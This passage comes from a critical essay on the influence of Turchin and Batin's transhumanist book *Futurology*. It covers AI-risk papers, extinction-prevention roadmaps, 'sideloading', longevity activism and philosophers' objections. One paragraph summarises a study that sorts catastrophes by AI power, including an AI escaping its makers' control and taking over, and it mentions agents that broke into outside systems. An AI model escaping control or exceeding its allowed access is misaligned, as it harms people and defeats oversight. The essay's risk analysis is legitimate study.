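Turchin has since written mainly in English. He tried to translate *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* (2008), was unhappy with the result and began turning its contents into articles instead. His later papers on risk therefore draw on that book at least as much as on *Futurology*.

David Denkenberger, an American engineer who studies how to feed people after a global disaster, co-wrote several of them. In a 2018 paper on AI risks, he and Turchin sort several dozen possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is at the time. Some could happen before an AI starts to improve itself, others while it is escaping its makers' control, and others after it has taken over the world with badly chosen goals. This improves on chapter 6 of *Futurology*, where the danger depends heavily on the step to super-AI. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 had not rewritten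 themselves, so they belong near the start of the list. But the classification can't show how likely each catastrophe is, and a long list can make remote dangers look as serious as near ones.

Turchin (2019) also began a newsletter about Russia and global risks. He argued that Russia combines advanced technology with poor management and a high tolerance for risk, while most prevention work happens in the United States, Britain and Sweden. Good policies in those countries may be useless if a catastrophe starts elsewhere. A month earlier, an explosion during a missile test near the northern village of Nyonoksa had killed at least five people, which fits his description.

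His numbers are less reliable. He says Russia's car accident rate is ten times that of developed countries. The World Health Organization estimated that Russia had 18 road deaths per 100,000 people in 2016, about six times the rate in Britain or Sweden but less than one and a half times the American rate. Crash rates are also a weak guide to how well a country runs its biological laboratories or nuclear forces. These objections don't undermine the argument about where prevention happens, because it requires only that a catastrophe could begin in a country that few risk researchers study.

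Turchin had developed his roadmaps for preventing extinction into a paper the year before, *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*. Plan A is to prevent a catastrophe, and Plan B is to survive one. Each plan moves from analysis to planning, funding and then action, first on a small scale and then on a large one. Turchin judges each measure by its chance of success, whether it would be ready in time, other possible uses of the money, and the risk it creates. The last criterion develops the warning on page 197 of *Futurology* that a global remedy can become a global risk. Plan B makes the choice in the book's title less absolute, because some people might survive a disaster that prevention failed to stop.

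In another 2018 paper, Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that if humanity is going to die out anyway, it should leave human DNA and a record of its culture under the surface of the Moon. A new civilisation might evolve on Earth, find the store and bring humans back. The store would have to last about 100 million years. The plan does nothing for anyone alive today unless the finders could and would recreate particular people, but it combines the two subjects of *Futurology* in a way the book, which treats extinction as final, did not.

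Turchin's work on personal survival has a similar series of fallbacks. Fighting ageing comes first, then cryonics, then "digital immortality", which means recording enough about a person for a future AI to reconstruct them. Some Russian transhumanists already record their lives with body cameras. Bernstein connects this habit to Fedorov, who imagined a museum where everyone would keep an archive of their own life and their ancestors' lives.

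Language models have given Turchin a way to start now. In 2024 he described "sideloading", in which someone writes a book-length prompt about their memories, opinions and manner of speaking, gives it to a language model, and keeps correcting the answers until they sound right. This is a big change from *Futurology*, which predicted that the copy would come from a brain. A prompt of 200,000 words contains about a megabyte of text. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so a record with one byte for each would be about 100 million times as large. Turchin could reply that the language model can already imitate people in general, so the prompt only has to supply what is unusual about one person. Perhaps that is enough for a convincing likeness, but the argument on page 186 is about exact copies and doesn't support the idea that a likeness would be the same person.

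### Batin's campaigns

Batin has stayed closer to the book's call for action. In 2012 his foundation helped organise an international conference in Moscow on the genetics of ageing, and he and other activists announced a "Longevity Party", which has life extension as its only issue and has won no seats. He later co-founded Open Longevity, which tried in 2017 to fund trials of anti-ageing treatments by selling crypto tokens.

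The activists' favourite model was the campaign by AIDS patients in the 1980s, who lobbied governments and drug companies and held huge demonstrations. Bernstein puts the activists' view as "We are all terminally ill from aging." They complained to her that they could not get thousands of people into the streets. This may be because Batin was asking healthy people to march for medicines that nobody had invented, while AIDS patients expected to die within a few years and were often demanding faster access to particular drugs.

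His views changed during these years. When Bernstein first argued with him, he thought the social sciences were unnecessary because biology was all anyone needed. He later came to describe transhumanism as a search for forms of cooperation, Bernstein told Kuchinov, which sounded to her like Fedorov. From about 2017, he and Turchin, especially Turchin, also argued that immortality was out of reach under capitalism, because competition between drug companies would turn into a chase for grants and a way to launder money.

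This argument has some merit. No company can profitably monopolise an old drug like rapamycin, so companies have little reason to pay for long human trials of it. In 2015, American researchers proposed testing metformin, another cheap old drug, against ageing, then spent years looking for funds. But private investors put about three billion dollars into Altos Labs, a company that started work in 2022 on making old cells young again. Investors do fund research on ageing, but they favour treatments that somebody can own. This supports public funding for trials of cheap drugs, but it falls far short of showing that capitalism makes immortality impossible.

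In 2024 the Russian health ministry asked research institutes to report their work against ageing. Journalists at Meduza and Sistema traced the idea to Mikhail Kovalchuk, a physicist close to Vladimir Putin. Batin had for years wanted the state to act, but the journalists did not connect the decision to him or to *Futurology*.

### The philosophers' objections

Russian academic philosophers have written a good deal about transhumanism, most of it hostile. Vladislav Lektorsky (2025), in *Humanism against Transhumanism*, treats it as a radical alternative to classical humanism. N. S. Shilovskaya, in *From a Society of Humanism to a Society of Transhumanism?*, thinks that it starts from humanist ideas but simulates and distorts them, and she draws parallels with religion. Turchin and Batin have a fair answer to the first part of her charge, since their definition of physical immortality includes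 the fulfilment of a person's interests, which is a humanist aim. A resemblance to religion doesn't show that a belief is false. Itskov's timetable looks bad because engineers missed its dates, whether or not it resembles prophecy.

Pavel Kaigorodov, in *Transhumanism*, discusses the philosopher Boris Yudin's suggestion that awareness of death may be what makes us human, so a being that would never die might lack what makes us human. This objection is much stronger against the last of the book's five steps than against the others. People who stopped ageing would still know that an accident would kill them eventually. They might think about death more than people do now, because they would have more to lose.

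Nikiforov makes a more damaging point when he counts the transhumanist future among the scenarios that end in humanity's death. Whether he is right depends on what an upload is. If it is only a replica, a humanity that uploaded itself and discarded its bodies would have died out, and the immortality and global catastrophe in the title of *Futurology* would be the same event. Turchin and Batin therefore need their theory of copies to be true for the sake of the species as well as for each person who uses the technology.

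Although Nikiforov criticizes Turchin and Batin, his call for Russia to give up liberal ideology and limit private property and the market is close to what they were saying about capitalism by then.

The philosopher David Dubrovsky takes the other side in *Cybernetic Immortality*, where he calls the goal a scientific problem of about the same type as space travel was when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky raised it at the turn of the twentieth century. He blames some of the scepticism on the size of the project and on scientists' fear of their superiors. The comparison is too generous. Tsiolkovsky had an equation that related a rocket's change in speed to its fuel and exhaust, so he could calculate what a flight would require. Nobody has a similar equation for moving a mind, or an agreed test of whether the move has worked.

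Bernstein's own, more practical criticism is that transhumanists rarely thought about the society they would wake up in. They told her that without their work everyone alive would certainly be dead within a hundred years, so survival had to come first. She saw some logic in this but thought it politically naive, because they assumed there would always be electricity, servers and somebody to top up the liquid nitrogen. In September 2021, during a fight for control of KrioRus, its director Valeria Udalova had tanks of frozen clients loaded onto trucks, which the police stopped on the road. *Futurology* is less open to this criticism than most transhumanist writing, since much of it is about how civilization could collapse. But a quarrel between managers can also end a client's chance of revival, and it is much more likely than a global catastrophe.

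### Evidence of the book's own influence

Much of this attention went to other people's projects. Nikiforov and Voronin both wrote about "Russia 2045", which had a rich founder and a timetable and was good at attracting publicity. In *Transhumanism, Science and Pseudoscience*, S. V. Tikhonova (2021) argues that academic philosophy and "marginal" transhumanism have enriched each other despite their quarrels, but she is describing a whole current of thought. The V. Turchin whom Dubrovsky lists among the supporters of cybernetic immortality is Valentin Turchin, an older computer scientist, not the Turchin who co-wrote this book.

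Bernstein's study reached a wide audience. Her CV lists a 2020 prize from the Society for the Anthropology of Europe and reviews in publications from *The Nation* to *Slavic Review* (Bernstein 2026), which shows outside interest in Russian immortalists, including Turchin and Batin. Kuchinov uses *Futurology* to identify the two men in notes, which shows that the book was part of their public reputation but not that it persuaded anyone.

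There is no clear evidence of an academic review of *Futurology*, a course that assigned it or a published translation. The publisher's English page describes the book but doesn't mention an English edition. As a popular book in Russian, *Futurology* could still have drawn readers into the movement without being discussed much in journals, but nobody has documented this.

The clearest continuation of the book is a paper on how AI could extend life, which Batin, Turchin, Denkenberger and two other colleagues published in the journal *Informatica* in 2017. They expected the AI of the time to help find drug combinations and measure ageing, so that people now alive might survive until much stronger AI arrived. Superintelligence might then make uploading possible and bring the chance of death close to zero. The paper restates the advice on page 191 of *Futurology* in academic form, but relies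 on AI at every stage to keep the reader alive.
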